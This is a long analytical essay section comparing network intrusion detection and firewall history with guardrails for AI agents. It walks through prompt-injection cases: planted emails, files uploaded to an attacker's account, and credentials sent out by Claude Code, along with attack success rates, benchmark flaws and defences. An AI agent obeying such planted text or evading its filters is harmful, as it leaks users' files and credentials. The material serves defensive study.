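Adjusting the inspector's strictness doesn't solve the problem. A stricter inspector accepts fewer stray packets, which reduces insertion, but it also rejects more packets that some receiver will accept, which makes evasion easier.

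Many of these differences were ordinary bugs that a vendor could fix. Ptacek and Newsham were more concerned about ambiguities, where the inspector cannot reach an important conclusion about a packet without a second source of information. For example, two fragments of a packet can overlap and contain different data for the same position. Windows NT 4.0 and Solaris 2.6 always kept the data that arrived first, whereas Linux and several other systems sometimes preferred the later data. An inspector therefore needed information about the operating system on every machine it watched, which it could not reliably get from the packets.

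The researchers tested four of the most popular commercial products. All four were vulnerable to all three kinds of attack.

### Forcing a single reading

The most direct reply to this argument was to remove the ambiguity before the traffic was interpreted. *Network Intrusion Detection* (Handley, Paxson and Kreibich, 2001) proposed a normaliser, a device that rewrites packets in transit so that they have only one reading. If a sender transmits the same part of a message twice with different contents, the normaliser replaces the second version with the first. The two versions are then identical, so inspection no longer depends on which one the receiver uses.

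Handley and colleagues went through the protocols systematically and found more than 70 such corrections. They also considered the simpler idea of treating strange packets as evidence of an attack. An administrator would then learn only that something might be happening, and ordinary networks carry a surprising amount of odd but harmless traffic.

Normalising also caused problems. Each packet has a counter that limits how many routers it can cross, and a packet with a low counter may pass the inspector but expire before it reaches the receiver. The normaliser can raise the counter, but as Handley and colleagues note, this breaks traceroute, a diagnostic program that sends packets with low counters on purpose. The normaliser's memory can also fill up, as a state table can. Unlike a passive inspector, it can then fail closed, meaning it stops traffic instead of letting it through unchecked,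 but an attacker can exploit this to cut off legitimate users.

Normalisers could not remove every ambiguity. TCP lets a sender mark one character as urgent, and Handley and colleagues describe a sender who transmits "robot" with the mark on the "b". Depending on its settings, the receiving application gets either "robot" or "root", and both are valid. The researchers doubted that this case mattered much in practice, but it shows that a normaliser using only the rules for packets cannot resolve an ambiguity that depends on the application.

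### Text the inspector cannot see

A normaliser must also be able to read the traffic. Handley and colleagues conceded in 2001 that little could be done about an encrypted channel between two machines that an attacker already controlled. Websites later adopted HTTPS, the encrypted form of HTTP, and by the end of the 2010s most web traffic was encrypted. A device in the middle could still see addresses and the amount of data, but not the content. Organisations could decrypt and re-encrypt the traffic at a gateway, or inspect it on the computer at the end of the connection, where it is readable.

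Agent guardrails mostly start at the endpoint, where traffic is already decrypted. A classifier in the runtime receives a web page in the form the agent will read, so encryption is a much smaller obstacle for it than it was for network inspectors.

Isolation can hide an agent's activity from security software. Many companies run endpoint detection software, which watches for suspicious behaviour on each employee's computer. This software cannot inspect Claude Cowork's virtual machine, which Anthropic says appears as a single opaque process. Administrators can retrieve event logs afterwards, but Anthropic acknowledges that this is not the same as live monitoring.

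Logs are an especially poor substitute here. Anthropic points out that once planted text has led an agent to send data out, the log shows only a successful call that the agent had permission to make. Like the 1998 inspector, someone reading that log has a copy of events and no way to stop them. Anthropic therefore prefers to check tool results before the model reads them, even though this adds delay. A check placed there can fail closed, meaning it can block tool results if it stops working.

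### Two readers of one email

The cause of failure that Ptacek and Newsham identified also exists in agents. When Ana's assistant searches her inbox, a classifier reads the stranger's email before the assistant does, and the two may treat it differently. Handley and colleagues sorted the causes of ambiguity on networks into three groups, and each has a fairly close counterpart in agents.

| Cause of the difference | On a network | With an agent |
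|---|---|---|
| The inspector's analysis is incomplete | It does not put fragments back together | A small classifier has not learned a language or style that the agent understands |
| The inspector does not know the receiver | Operating systems keep different versions of overlapping data | The same sentence sways one model and not another, or matters only under certain requests |
| The inspector does not know what will arrive | A packet expires on the way | The runtime cuts a long page short, or saves a passage and shows it to the agent in a later session |

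Insertion and evasion also have counterparts. Harmless text that the agent ignores can make a classifier less likely to flag an input, and the agent can act on a sentence that the classifier treated as harmless. Anthropic notes that the classifier can be a small, fast model because it doesn't have to do the agent's reasoning. This saves time and money, but a small model is also more likely to interpret a difficult passage differently from a large one.

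Using a copy of the agent's own model as the filter is one way to narrow the gap. The network equivalent was to inspect traffic on the receiving machine, which worked well in principle because the inspector could see how that machine interpreted the traffic. The benefit is less clear with language models. A copy of the agent's model will probably interpret the email as the agent does, but it may therefore be misled by the same text.

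Even if a filter read text exactly as the assistant does, it would have no way to tell whether a statement like "Tom has a new address" is true. The 1998 inspectors mostly did not have this problem, because once they had reconstructed the receiver's text, they only needed to search it for a known string. The same problem arises when harmful text comes from a trusted person. In a February 2026 exercise at Anthropic, a researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a harmful request, and Claude Code carried it out in 24 of 25 runs. Anthropic's explanation is that a classifier has nothing unusual to find when the user typed the instruction.

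Normalisation is also harder to copy than inspection. A protocol's specification defines which packets are valid, so a normaliser can choose one valid reading and impose it, but no specification defines which sentences in an email are instructions. "Tom needs the delivery hours by Friday" may be a fact, a request or both, and how Ana would want her assistant to treat it depends on what she had asked for. Abdelnabi and colleagues do normalise messages between negotiating agents, by replacing ordinary language with a small grammar of fixed fields, but such fields don't suit an open inbox like Ana's.

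### Rewriting as a partial remedy

The closest equivalent to a normaliser for ordinary text is the Sanitizer, the language model that rewrites each tool result before the agent sees it. Unlike a normaliser, it outputs natural language, which may be as ambiguous as the text it replaced.

Bhagwatkar and colleagues tested it on AgentDojo's 949 combinations of tasks and attacks, with OpenAI's GPT-4o as the agent. The attack success rate is the share of attacks in which the agent does what the attacker wanted. The figures for CaMeL come from its developers, because Bhagwatkar and colleagues could not fully reproduce them.

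| Defence | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed, under attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.0% | 50.0% | 57.7% |
| Injection detector | 41.5% | 21.1% | 8.0% |
| Minimizer | 70.0% | 50.0% | 18.2% |
| Sanitizer | 74.1% | 69.2% | 0% |
| Minimizer and Sanitizer | 58.4% | 58.6% | 0% |
| CaMeL | 53.6% | 54.5% | 0% |

The Sanitizer stopped every attack, and the agent completed far more of its tasks under attack with the Sanitizer than without it. Without an attack, the Sanitizer lowered the task completion rate by about nine percentage points. That estimate is imprecise because each of the two completion rates has a margin of error of more than five points. Bhagwatkar and colleagues found nine tasks on which the agent did worse with the Sanitizer in at least two of three runs. In seven of them, the Sanitizer had kept the necessary information and the agent made a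 mistake anyway.

They then made the test harder. AgentDojo's attacks are not adaptive, meaning that the attacker does not revise them in response to how a particular defence behaves. The new test used only AgentDojo's workplace-chat tasks and had three stages: standard attacks, prewritten attacks that relied on disguise, and attacks from a language model that had been told about the defence and revised its attack over ten rounds. Each later stage was used only if the earlier attacks had failed. They compared the Sanitizer with PromptArmor, which uses a language model to find the planted text and then deletes the passages that match.

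| Additional attacks that succeeded | PromptArmor | Sanitizer |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 8.0% | 0% |
| Disguised | 64.0% | 12.5% |
| Adaptive | 3.5% | 17.5% |
| Total | 75.5% | 30.0% |

Bhagwatkar and colleagues think the Sanitizer did better because it rewrites the tool result, so it depends less on recognising the exact passage to cut. If that is right, it supports the comparison with normalisation, since changing what the receiver reads worked better than trying to find and remove the attack. The agent completed 57.5% of its tasks with either defence, so the Sanitizer's advantage did not come from blocking more work.

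The adaptive stage is less encouraging. The Sanitizer had withstood the first two stages in 87.5% of cases, and the adaptive attacker then succeeded in a fifth of those. PromptArmor had withstood them in 28% of cases, and the attacker succeeded in an eighth of those. This doesn't prove that the Sanitizer is weaker against adaptive attacks, because the cases left for PromptArmor were presumably the hardest to break. But the attacker more than doubled the Sanitizer's failures in only ten rounds, and a determined attacker could try more.

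GPT-4o is also an old model. Its training data ends in October 2023, while that of Anthropic's September 2026 models runs to June 2026. A Sanitizer built on a current model might catch more, but the attacker could use a current model too. The gap between the fixed and adaptive results is probably a better guide to the future than either result alone.

### Faults in the tests

Bhagwatkar and colleagues claim "perfect security" on four public benchmarks in their abstract, yet 16% of the attacks on one of them, Agent Security Bench, still succeeded against the Sanitizer. They blame the benchmark, and they have a good case. The benchmark gave the agent the attacker's tools whether or not the agent had chosen them, and counted any use of one as a successful attack, even though some of these tools did nothing harmful. When the researchers let an undefended agent choose its own tools, with the attacker's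 still among the options, the attack success rate dropped from about 74% to 9%.

The same benchmark measured useful work badly. Its tools returned fixed answers regardless of what the agent asked, and the score depended on whether the agent had called the expected tools. One model earned perfect scores by calling every available tool at every step.

AgentDojo had different faults. In some tasks the planted text replaced information that the agent needed, such as the amount on a bill, so the agent failed even if it ignored the attack. Other tasks were scored too rigidly. In one, an agent that sent the right summary scored zero if it also sent the recipient another message, because the rule required exactly one new message in the inbox. After repairs, an undefended agent completed 72% of tasks under one type of attack, up from 61%.

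InjecAgent, another of the four, did not measure whether agents completed their tasks, so a filter that deleted everything would have scored perfectly on it.

These faults distort the results in different directions. Agent Security Bench made agents look more vulnerable than they were, and AgentDojo made them look less useful under attack. All the benchmarks also used old, easily recognised attacks, which made the defences look more effective than they were. On InjecAgent, the attacks its designers had strengthened succeeded less often than the basic ones, probably because they looked more malicious.

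Similarly, a network inspection product could recognise every attack on its list, and so do well on a test made from it, but fail when someone changed how the packets arrived.

A more recent case is the classifier that approves actions in Claude Code's auto mode. *The safety number that was zero until someone tried* (Heaton, 2026) reports that Anthropic commissioned an outside firm to run 72 attack scenarios ten times each, and that none of the 720 attempts succeeded. The security researcher Johann Rehberger then used an attack designed for the system and succeeded in roughly 60% to 80% of a small number of attempts. If the 720 attempts had been a random sample of all possible attacks, a true success rate above about 0.4% would have been unlikely. But attackers do not choose at random, so a statistical margin of error is of little use for predicting how often their chosen attack will succeed.

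### One attempt and a hundred

The most informative recent figures are attack success rates after many tries. In May 2026 Anthropic reported results for its model Claude Opus 4.7 on a benchmark run by the testing company Gray Swan. Attacks succeeded about 0.1% of the time on a single attempt and about 5% to 6% after 100 adaptive attempts.

If *k* attempts were independent and each had the same chance *p* of success, the chance of at least one success would be 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. For *p* = 0.001 and *k* = 100, this is about 9.5%. The reported figure is clearly lower, which suggests that the attempts are not independent, but rounding weakens this evidence. If the true rate for one attempt were 0.06%, Anthropic could still describe it as roughly 0.1%, and 100 independent attempts would give 5.8%.

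Repeated attacks on an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, were not independent of one another. VentureBeat, citing Anthropic's February 2026 documentation, reports that when the model operated a graphical interface without extra safeguards, attacks succeeded 17.8% of the time on one attempt and 78.6% of the time by the 200th. If the attempts had been independent, the success rate would have passed 78.6% by the eighth and reached nearly 100% long before the 200th.

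The likely reason is that some situations are much more vulnerable than others. Suppose an attack works 1.25% of the time in 8 out of 100 scenarios and never works in the other 92. The average success rate for a single attempt is 0.1%. After 100 attempts on each scenario, the attacker can expect at least one success in 5.7 of the 100 scenarios, which fits Anthropic's figures. But in each of the 8 vulnerable scenarios, the chance of at least one success is about 72%, so the average understates the risk to anyone whose agent is in one of them.

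Attackers can also spread their attempts across many victims. If someone sends one planted email to each of 10,000 agents and the 0.1% rate applies, they should expect about ten successes. Dependence between the attempts would change how the successes cluster but not their average number.

Evading network inspection depended much less on chance than attacking an agent does. If an inspector and a receiver handled overlapping fragments differently, they usually did so every time, so a vendor could reproduce the fault and fix it. An attack on an agent may fail nine times and succeed on the tenth with the same text. Each attempt is therefore less reliable for the attacker, but it is also harder for a defender to confirm that a fix has worked.

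Most of these figures do not isolate the effect of guardrails. Anthropic counts a model's training, its instructions and the classifiers around it as one layer of defence, and the Opus 4.7 result covers that whole layer. The Opus 4.6 figures are more useful here because they compare results with and without safeguards. By the 200th attempt, the attack success rate was 57.1% with safeguards and 78.6% without them, so the safeguards prevented about a quarter of the eventual break-ins. In a restricted coding environment, the same model withstood all 200 attempts without any safeguards, so the setting had a larger effect than the safeguards did.

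Newer models resist prompt injection better. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude Mythos 5 had the best result yet on a Gray Swan prompt injection benchmark. Digital Applied (2026), a consultancy's summary of the same document, puts the success rate of adaptive attacks on coding tasks at 0.41% for Mythos 5 and 2.09% for Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, describes them as the company's most robust models yet on an external test of indirect prompt injection. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November.

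OpenAI's latest published results show that indirect injections are still harder to resist than direct ones. Cross (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, reports that the model resisted 99.99% of direct injections in OpenAI's tests but only 97.13% of indirect ones. The 2.87% of indirect injections that succeeded can't be compared with Anthropic's percentages, because the companies used different attacks and allowed different numbers of attempts.

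### A second source of information

Network inspectors improved unevenly after 1998. Cheng, Lin and colleagues (2012) tested three newer systems in *Evasion Techniques* and found that attacks based on conflicting duplicates of a packet had become less effective, while several others could still get through. Conflicting duplicates are the kind of attack that normalisation handles best. Attacks that changed the form of the content were harder to handle, because a normaliser had to know how each application would read it. For example, Microsoft's web server treated a backslash in an address as a slash, but Apache's did not.

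Agent filters work almost entirely on content of this harder kind. They will probably become good at stopping known attacks, as the Sanitizer already is, but continue to fail against attackers who study a particular filter. A better model can narrow the difference between how the filter and the agent interpret text, but it cannot supply facts missing from the text.

Ptacek and Newsham's definition of ambiguity suggests another remedy, getting those facts from somewhere else. *NetInjectBench* (Shayoni, Shoaib and colleagues, 2026) tested this with agents that help run computer networks. The agents read tickets, alerts and chat messages, some of which contained planted instructions or false claims that a manager had approved a change. The researchers ran 80 attack scenarios on each of three small language models. Without a defence, the agents took an unsafe action in 82.5% of the 240 attacks.

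Warnings and other changes to the agent's instructions reduced the share of attacks that led to an unsafe action to between 18% and 26%. A second language model that reviewed each proposed action, without seeing the untrusted text, reduced it to 10%. Blocking the most dangerous tool reduced it to 5%, but also blocked every legitimate change. The last defence checked the device, the exact modification and the permitted time against the organisation's approval records, instead of relying on the messages. With this check, none of the 240 attacks led to an unsafe action, and all the approved changes went through.

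That result depends on the attacker being unable to alter the records, and the attacks were fixed in advance. It also comes from unusually well-defined work, where someone has already written down what is allowed. But the check did not judge whether a message was persuasive, so a more persuasive message would not have defeated it. Ana's assistant could check the false address the same way if her company kept a reliable list of its suppliers' contacts. It would still need a filter for new suppliers and for the wording of the reply.

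## Does an allowed destination become the way out?

Filters that judge content make mistakes, so many designers also limit where data can go, usually with an allowlist, which blocks every destination not on it. Code that can contact only five approved websites cannot send stolen files to a sixth. Firewall administrators relied on the same idea, and attackers and ordinary software developers responded by using whatever the firewall let through.

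### Email and public websites

Some of the most disruptive attacks of 2000 and 2001 came in through email and public web servers, which firewalls had to leave open.

The ILOVEYOU virus hit US federal agencies on 4 May 2000. It came as an email attachment, typically from someone the recipient knew, and opening it sent copies to everyone in the recipient's address book. Closing the mail port would have stopped the virus, but the agencies needed email. According to GAO's *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2000), testimony from Congress's investigative office, many agencies set up filters to reject the messages. New versions with labels such as "Joke" and "Mother's Day" got past those filters, and some filters blocked the agencies' own warnings because they mentioned the virus by name. The Department of Health and Human Services received about three million infected messages, and parts of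 it had disrupted email for up to six days.

Code Red, a worm that infected web servers, spread without any action by users. In *Code-Red*, Moore, Shannon and Brown (2002) counted more than 359,000 infected computers in under 14 hours on 19 July 2001. GAO's *Information Security* (2001) reports that the Defense Department had to shut down its public websites briefly. Shutting down a website protects it, but a firewall is supposed to make that unnecessary.

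Many organisations assumed that someone would eventually break into a public server, and tried to limit the damage. Ingham and Forrest describe the usual arrangement, which puts mail and web servers on a separate network called a demilitarised zone, or DMZ. Machines on the internal network can open connections to the DMZ, but machines in the DMZ cannot open connections to the internal network. An intruder who takes over the web server therefore still has a firewall between them and the internal network.

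SirCam, a virus from the same summer, is a closer precedent for what has happened to agents, because it sent data out. It emailed files from a folder on the infected computer to addresses it found there. GAO reports that an infected FBI computer sent out private documents, though none were sensitive or classified. Firewalls ordinarily permitted outgoing email, so one that checked only ports would have let these messages through.

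Ingham and Forrest give the rise of email attacks as an example of how firewalls changed attackers' behaviour. The size of this effect is hard to judge, because email was also becoming the easiest way to reach millions of people, and the Morris worm had exploited mail software in 1988, when hardly anyone had a firewall. But firewalls closed many of the alternatives, which made the remaining openings more useful to attackers.

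### Everything over port 80

Software developers had their own reason to run new applications over HTTP on port 80. Most customers had already opened that port, whereas an application that used its own port needed every customer's firewall administrator to agree to open it.

In *On the use of HTTP as a Substrate*, an advisory document in the internet's standards series, Keith Moore (2002) wrote that firewalls created "a strong incentive" to build new applications on existing protocols. He listed six other reasons for choosing HTTP, including its familiarity and the chance to reuse existing programs, so firewalls were only part of the cause.

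*Firewall Enhancement Protocol (FEP)* (Gaynor and Bradner, 2001), an April Fools' Day joke, proposed carrying all internet traffic inside web requests so that anyone could use any application with "no need to waste time involving any managers for approval". The joke depended on the fact that firewalls were built to stop outsiders and did little to stop a machine inside the network from cooperating with them. In October 2023, *Proxying IP in HTTP* (Pauly, Schinazi and colleagues) standardized a way to send arbitrary internet packets through a web server that agrees to relay them.

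SOAP, a protocol that Microsoft helped design, lets a program on one computer run functions on another. Schneier (2000), in *Crypto-Gram*, described it as basically remote procedure calls over HTTP. An administrator who had opened port 80 for web pages had therefore also opened it for these calls, without deciding to. Microsoft assured developers in its documentation that SOAP would work from either side of a firewall, since most firewalls let HTTP pass. The February 2002 issue of *Crypto-Gram* quoted that assurance and called on Microsoft to withdraw its version of SOAP.

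Moore advised developers to give a substantially new service its own port, so that administrators could tell it apart from ordinary web traffic. He also argued that a site that blocks unknown protocols presumably does so on purpose, and that getting around its policy is not an acceptable reason to use HTTP. He had made a similar case on a W3C mailing list in August 2001, and someone replied that intruders would not respect port reservations, so any open port needed some content filtering anyway. That was true of attackers, but Moore's rule would still have helped administrators control legitimate software, which accounts for most of the traffic through a firewall.

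Developers largely did the opposite of what Moore advised. By 2012, a large and growing share of internet traffic ran directly over HTTP, according to *HTTP* by Popa, Wendell and Ghodsi. Nottingham's *Building Protocols with HTTP* (2022), which replaced Moore's advice, lists the ability to pass firewalls among HTTP's attractions and warns that some networks may block other ports.

Protocols also changed which side opens the connection. The older form of FTP required an outside server to connect to a machine inside the firewall. Ingham and Forrest note that newer protocols typically have the inside machine open the connection, because firewalls often restrict outgoing connections less. They call the whole process co-evolution and report that it led more organisations to use web proxies.

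### The right address and the wrong account

Anthropic's Claude Cowork runs code in a virtual machine that can contact only the domains on an allowlist. The list includes the domain of Anthropic's API, which programs use to access its models and which Cowork cannot run without. The API also lets any Anthropic customer upload files to their own account.

In January 2026, PromptArmor, a security firm that shares its name with a defence Bhagwatkar and colleagues tested, showed that a malicious document could make Cowork upload a user's other files to an attacker's Anthropic account. Willison (2026) described the finding in *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* on 14 January, and Cloud Security Alliance's *Top 6 Claude Cowork Security Risks to Watch* dates the demonstration to within 48 hours of Cowork's launch. The Decoder's *Claude Cowork hit with file-stealing prompt injection days after Anthropic's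 launch* reports that the attack worked on Claude Haiku, Anthropic's weakest model, and on Claude Opus 4.5, its most capable at the time. The demonstrations give no success rate, but they show that a stronger model was not enough to prevent the theft.

The filter on outgoing traffic worked as designed. It let the files through because the request was going to an approved domain, but it did not check whose account would receive them.

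Anthropic lists this case among the risks it missed, but it may have known about the flaw before it launched Cowork. According to Security Boulevard's *Vulnerability in Anthropic’s Claude Code Shows Up in Cowork* (2026), PromptArmor's researchers said that the same flaw had come to light in Claude Code in October 2025, and that Anthropic had acknowledged it without fixing it. Anthropic had instead advised users not to give the agent access to sensitive files. On 16 January, Apostol (2026) reported in *Anthropic Claude Vulnerability Exposes Cowork AI to Data Exfiltration via Prompt Injection* that Anthropic was updating the virtual machine.

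The fix is a proxy inside the virtual machine that intercepts all traffic to Anthropic's API. It forwards a request only if the request carries that virtual machine's token, a temporary credential that Anthropic issues for one session. The proxy therefore blocks requests that use anyone else's credentials, even though their destination is on the allowlist. It also removes an indirect route by blocking headers that could make Anthropic's servers fetch material.

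Anthropic could not put this check on its servers, because a request from Cowork looks the same there as one from any other customer's program. Only a check inside the virtual machine can use the request's origin. Ingham and Forrest saw the same advantage in distributed firewalls.

Anthropic used to think of the allowlist as a filter on destinations, but it concluded from this case that each entry is better treated as a "capability grant". Approving a domain gives the agent every function that anyone can reach there, including functions the administrator has never heard of. InfoQ's *Anthropic Details How It Contains Claude Across Web, Code, and Cowork* reached the same conclusion. Firewall administrators had the same problem with SOAP 25 years earlier.

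The token check is a good fix for one domain, but it will be harder to repeat for others. Anthropic runs both the agent and the API, so it could issue a special token and write a proxy that recognises it. An allowlist may also contain a code-hosting site, a file store and a calendar service, and each has its own way of identifying accounts. Someone would have to write and maintain a check for each, much as the makers of application gateways had to write a proxy for each protocol. The fix also adds custom code, which Anthropic considers the weakest part of its systems.

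An attacker might also borrow domains other than Anthropic's that people have good reason to trust. NHIMG's *Claude Cowork file exfiltration exposes AI agent isolation gaps* mentions a demonstration by the monitoring company Datadog that used agents built with Microsoft's Copilot Studio. An agent hosted on a Microsoft domain could show users a deceptive request for access to their accounts and pass the resulting credentials to an attacker. The demonstration had no reported victims. Here the attacker would use the trusted domain to deceive a person rather than to get past a filter.

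### When the user makes the request

Data can also leave because an authorised person asks the agent to send it. In the February 2026 exercise at Anthropic, an employee received an email that looked like a normal request from a colleague and included a prompt to run. Most of the prompt was routine setup, but one part asked Claude Code to collect the employee's cloud credentials and send them to an outside server, and it complied in 24 of 25 runs.

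All 25 runs used the same prompt, so they show how reliably that prompt worked, not how often agents obey such requests in general. One employee's mistake also doesn't show how many others would have made it, though a single success is enough for an attacker.

The harmful instruction was part of the user's own request, so a classifier had nothing unusual to find. Each step also resembled legitimate work, since developers often read configuration files and send data to servers.

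Anthropic adds that a human contractor with the same instructions would have done the same thing. Many would have, but a careful one might have asked why a colleague wanted credentials sent to an unfamiliar address. A guardrail could enforce that kind of caution with a fixed rule that credentials never leave the machine, whoever asks. The rule would not need to detect anything unusual about the request.

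Like ILOVEYOU, the exercise came by email from an apparently familiar sender and needed the recipient to run something. But a written request has no fixed code for a virus scanner to recognise.

According to Anthropic, only limits on the agent's environment work in this situation. One limit blocks traffic to unapproved destinations, and another keeps the credentials where the agent can't read them. The Cowork case suggests that the second is more dependable, because an agent can't send credentials it can't read. An allowlist would have stopped the agent from sending them to an unknown server, but perhaps not to an attacker's account at an approved service.

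Withholding data works less well when the agent needs that data for its task. Cowork could read the files in the January demonstration because the user had given it the folder, and it would have been useless without them. The DMZ had the same limitation, since it protected the machines behind a public web server but not the web pages on the server.

After the exercise, staff posted the prompt in Anthropic's internal Slack to discuss it. Someone then pointed out that some of the company's agents read Slack. The team added a distinctive piece of text to the discussion so that it would notice if an agent picked up the prompt.

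### A tool does more than a port

Agents need open channels as much as networks did, so attacks are likely to move into permitted traffic again. The Cowork case is an example, and it involved a product from a company with a large security staff.

Agents also make the problem bigger, because approving one service can give them many functions. An open port 25 connects an outsider to one mail program, which accepts a few commands. A mail tool may let an agent search years of messages, read any of them, write to anyone and delete what it has sent. The Cloud Security Alliance observes that an injection that would make a chatbot leak a conversation can make Cowork take files, run commands, send messages in the user's name and schedule itself to run again. If an administrator approves 20 services with 50 functions each, the agent gets 1,000 functions.

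The same tool can often receive and send data. The ILOVEYOU worm arrived by email, and the SirCam worm sent files out by email. An agent with a mail tool can both receive a harmful instruction and carry it out through the same approved connection.

A tool can also change after it has been approved. Anthropic warns that a tool hosted by another company may behave differently at any time, whereas a user can inspect a locally installed tool and keep it at one version. Developers of hosted tools have much the same incentive as the designers of SOAP, because adding a function to a tool that customers already allow is easier than asking them to approve a new one. There is little evidence yet that developers do this to avoid a review, but approved tools can keep gaining functions without that motive.

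### Can permissions be narrower than ports?

A good objection to this prediction is that an administrator can restrict an agent much more tightly than a port. A rule that opens port 25 applies to every message, all day, whatever its purpose. A permission for Ana's assistant could allow one email to Tom and then expire. Sapien, the Google design that writes a policy for each request, already works roughly like this.

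HTTP made ports less informative, but it also makes some of this precision possible. Nottingham notes that web addresses allow fine-grained access control, so an administrator can permit one function of a service and refuse another at the same domain. Anthropic says that Cowork can be given read-only access to a folder, or permission to change files but not delete them, and that the company can revoke a session's token without affecting the user's own access. It also says an agent that can only read a database is suitable for many more uses than one that can change live data.

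How much this helps depends on what the permission covers. Suppose Ana's mail provider also stores files for its customers, and her assistant makes four requests to it:

| Request to the mail provider | Check the destination | Also check the account | Also check the function and recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email the delivery hours to Tom from Ana's account | pass | pass | pass |
| Upload Ana's files to a stranger's account | pass | block | block |
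| Forward the week's mail to a stranger from Ana's account | pass | pass | block |
| Email Tom the delivery hours and a confidential price list from Ana's account | pass | pass | pass |

The second request resembles the Cowork case, and a check like Anthropic's stops it. The third gets past that check because the attacker doesn't need a separate login. Email, chat and shared documents are meant to carry messages from one person's account to another's, so a guardrail for these tools has to check the recipient. A policy written for the task can specify who that should be. The fourth request uses the right account, function and recipient, and only the text is wrong.

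Network administrators could also narrow a permitted channel, but this was laborious and the results were mixed. Ingham and Forrest describe a 1997 attempt by Martin and colleagues to block Java applets, small programs that web pages sent to the browser. The researchers could not tell dangerous applets from safe ones, so they recommended blocking all of them, which meant users lost the harmless ones too. Their proxy removed the tags that loaded applets and rejected files that had the usual extension for compiled Java programs or began with the four bytes found at the start of every such program. To find the tags, the proxy had to interpret each page as the browser would. It still did not look inside compressed archives, where developers commonly put applets.

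Agents have an advantage over those proxies because a language model can draft a narrow policy for each request in seconds. This removes much of the work that kept firewall rules broad. Drafting helps less when a request depends on mail the assistant has not read yet, because the policy then has to be broad or wait for Ana's approval.

Per-task permissions should therefore close many of the routes that a list of domains leaves open, including the one in the Cowork case. Companies that rely on the list alone can expect more cases like it, particularly with services where strangers can also open accounts. The objection is weaker for content, because Ana's assistant has to send Tom some text, and permission to send it does not determine what the text reveals.

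## How do rule errors, tired users and the market shape what a guardrail does in practice?

A narrow permission protects an agent only if someone writes it correctly and nobody replaces it with a broader one to save time. Many firewalls failed in both ways, even when the software applied its rules exactly.

### Like programming in assembly language

In 1992 Chapman compared writing packet filters to programming in assembly language, which stays close to a processor's own instructions. Routers could process tables of rules quickly, but administrators had to translate everything they wanted into those tables by hand.

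In one of Chapman's examples, a company shares a project with a university. The company wants to open its project subnet to the whole university and keep the rest of its network closed. One of the university's subnets is a known haven for intruders, so the administrator adds a rule about it.

| Rule | From | To | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | the university | the project subnet | permit |
| B | the intruders' subnet | anywhere in the company | deny |
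| C | anywhere | anywhere | deny |

Since the project is open to the whole university, a packet from the intruders' subnet to the project subnet should pass. It does pass on a router that applies the rules in the order written, because rule A comes first. But some routers sorted the rules to put the most specific addresses first, so they applied rule B before rule A and blocked the packet. Rule B was never needed, because rule C already kept the intruders' subnet out of the rest of the company. Without rule B, both kinds of router get the right result.

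Chapman expected most administrators to read this three-rule example several times before they understood it. Many routers also gave them no way to test a set of rules. This mistake blocks legitimate work, so somebody will complain, but when a rule permits too much, everything appears to be fine.

### What Wool found in real rule sets

Companies guard their firewall rules closely, so for years the evidence that administrators wrote them badly was mostly anecdotal. *A Quantitative Study of Firewall Configuration Errors* (Wool, 2004) examined 37 rule sets from Check Point firewalls, collected in 2000 and 2001, which ranged from 5 to 2,671 rules. Wool checked them for 12 errors, such as letting outsiders use Windows file sharing, that went against widely accepted security advice.

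Nine of the 12 errors appeared in more than half of the firewalls. Almost 80% of the firewalls let any service into the network and allowed access to the firewall itself through insecure protocols such as Telnet. Only one firewall had just a single error.

Complicated rule sets had more errors. Wool's complexity score adds the number of rules, the number of named machines and groups that support them, and the number of pairs of networks the firewall connects. For a firewall with *I* network interfaces, the score is:

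*RC* = rules + objects + *I*(*I* − 1)/2

The number of errors was roughly ln(*RC*) + 1.5, or about 8.5 of the 12 at the average *RC* score of 1,121. Every firewall with three errors or fewer scored below 100, but two others that scored below 100 had at least six errors.

Wool (2010), in *Trends in Firewall Configuration Errors*, repeated an earlier study of firewall errors using 54 Check Point and 30 Cisco rule sets from 2003 to 2005, and checked for 36 errors that could occur on either product. On a revised complexity score, a firewall scoring 1,000 had about 14 errors and one scoring 10,000 had about 22. 42% of the firewalls let in traffic to Windows file-sharing services, which several worms had used to spread. More than 60% had a rule that let some machines use any service to reach any destination.

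Neither sample was random. The organisations had paid for an audit or for analysis software, perhaps because they already suspected a problem, and Wool co-founded a company that sells such software. The link between complexity and errors is also partly arithmetic, because each type of error counted once per firewall, and a firewall with a thousand rules had many more chances to include it than one with ten.

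This weakens Wool's advice to give each new part of the network its own small firewall. By the 2010 formula, ten firewalls that each score 1,000 would have about 140 errors in total, compared with 22 in one that scores 10,000. The better argument for splitting is that each error then exposes only one part of the network.

Default settings made a clearer difference. In the 2004 study, firewalls on older Check Point software averaged 9.63 errors and those on newer versions averaged 7.17. The newer versions no longer turned on three very broad rules by default, and they added a wizard that wrote some protective rules automatically. Customers who upgraded kept their old rules, which probably explains why the improvement was not larger. The 2010 study counted only errors in rules that administrators had written themselves and found no improvement from one version to the next.

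### Tools that wrote and read the rules

Chapman had proposed a "filter compiler" that would turn a readable policy into rules for a router. *Firmato* (Bartal, Mayer and colleagues, 2004) describes one built at Bell Labs. In one part of a file, the administrator gives machines roles, such as mail server or web server, and states which services each role may use with each other role. A separate part describes the network. Firmato then generates the rules for every firewall, even if the firewalls come from different manufacturers.

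Bell Labs used Firmato on a working firewall for several months from November 1999. As a precaution, administrators left the old firewall in place behind the new one and logged incoming traffic that the old one still had to block. When they later moved several servers, they made a small change to the network description and Firmato regenerated the rules, which saved many hours of editing. The trial stopped when the last of Firmato's developers at Bell Labs and the senior firewall administrator both left. The test was also fairly easy because the firewall had fewer than 50 rules.

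*Fang* (2000) presents a tool that works out what an existing set of rules permits. This helps administrators who inherit firewalls that someone else configured. They can ask which outside machines can reach the public servers, and with which services. Mayer, Wool and Ziskind point out that the tool sends no packets, so administrators can check rules before putting them into use. According to Ingham and Forrest, a commercial successor, the Lumeta Firewall Analyzer, generated its queries automatically.

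These tools reduced the difficulty that Chapman described, but their availability was not enough to fix ordinary firewalls. The rule sets in Wool's second study date from after both Firmato and Fang, and they still contained errors. Fang could also show that outsiders could reach a database, but it could not determine whether the company wanted to allow that.

### Ninety-seven approvals in a hundred

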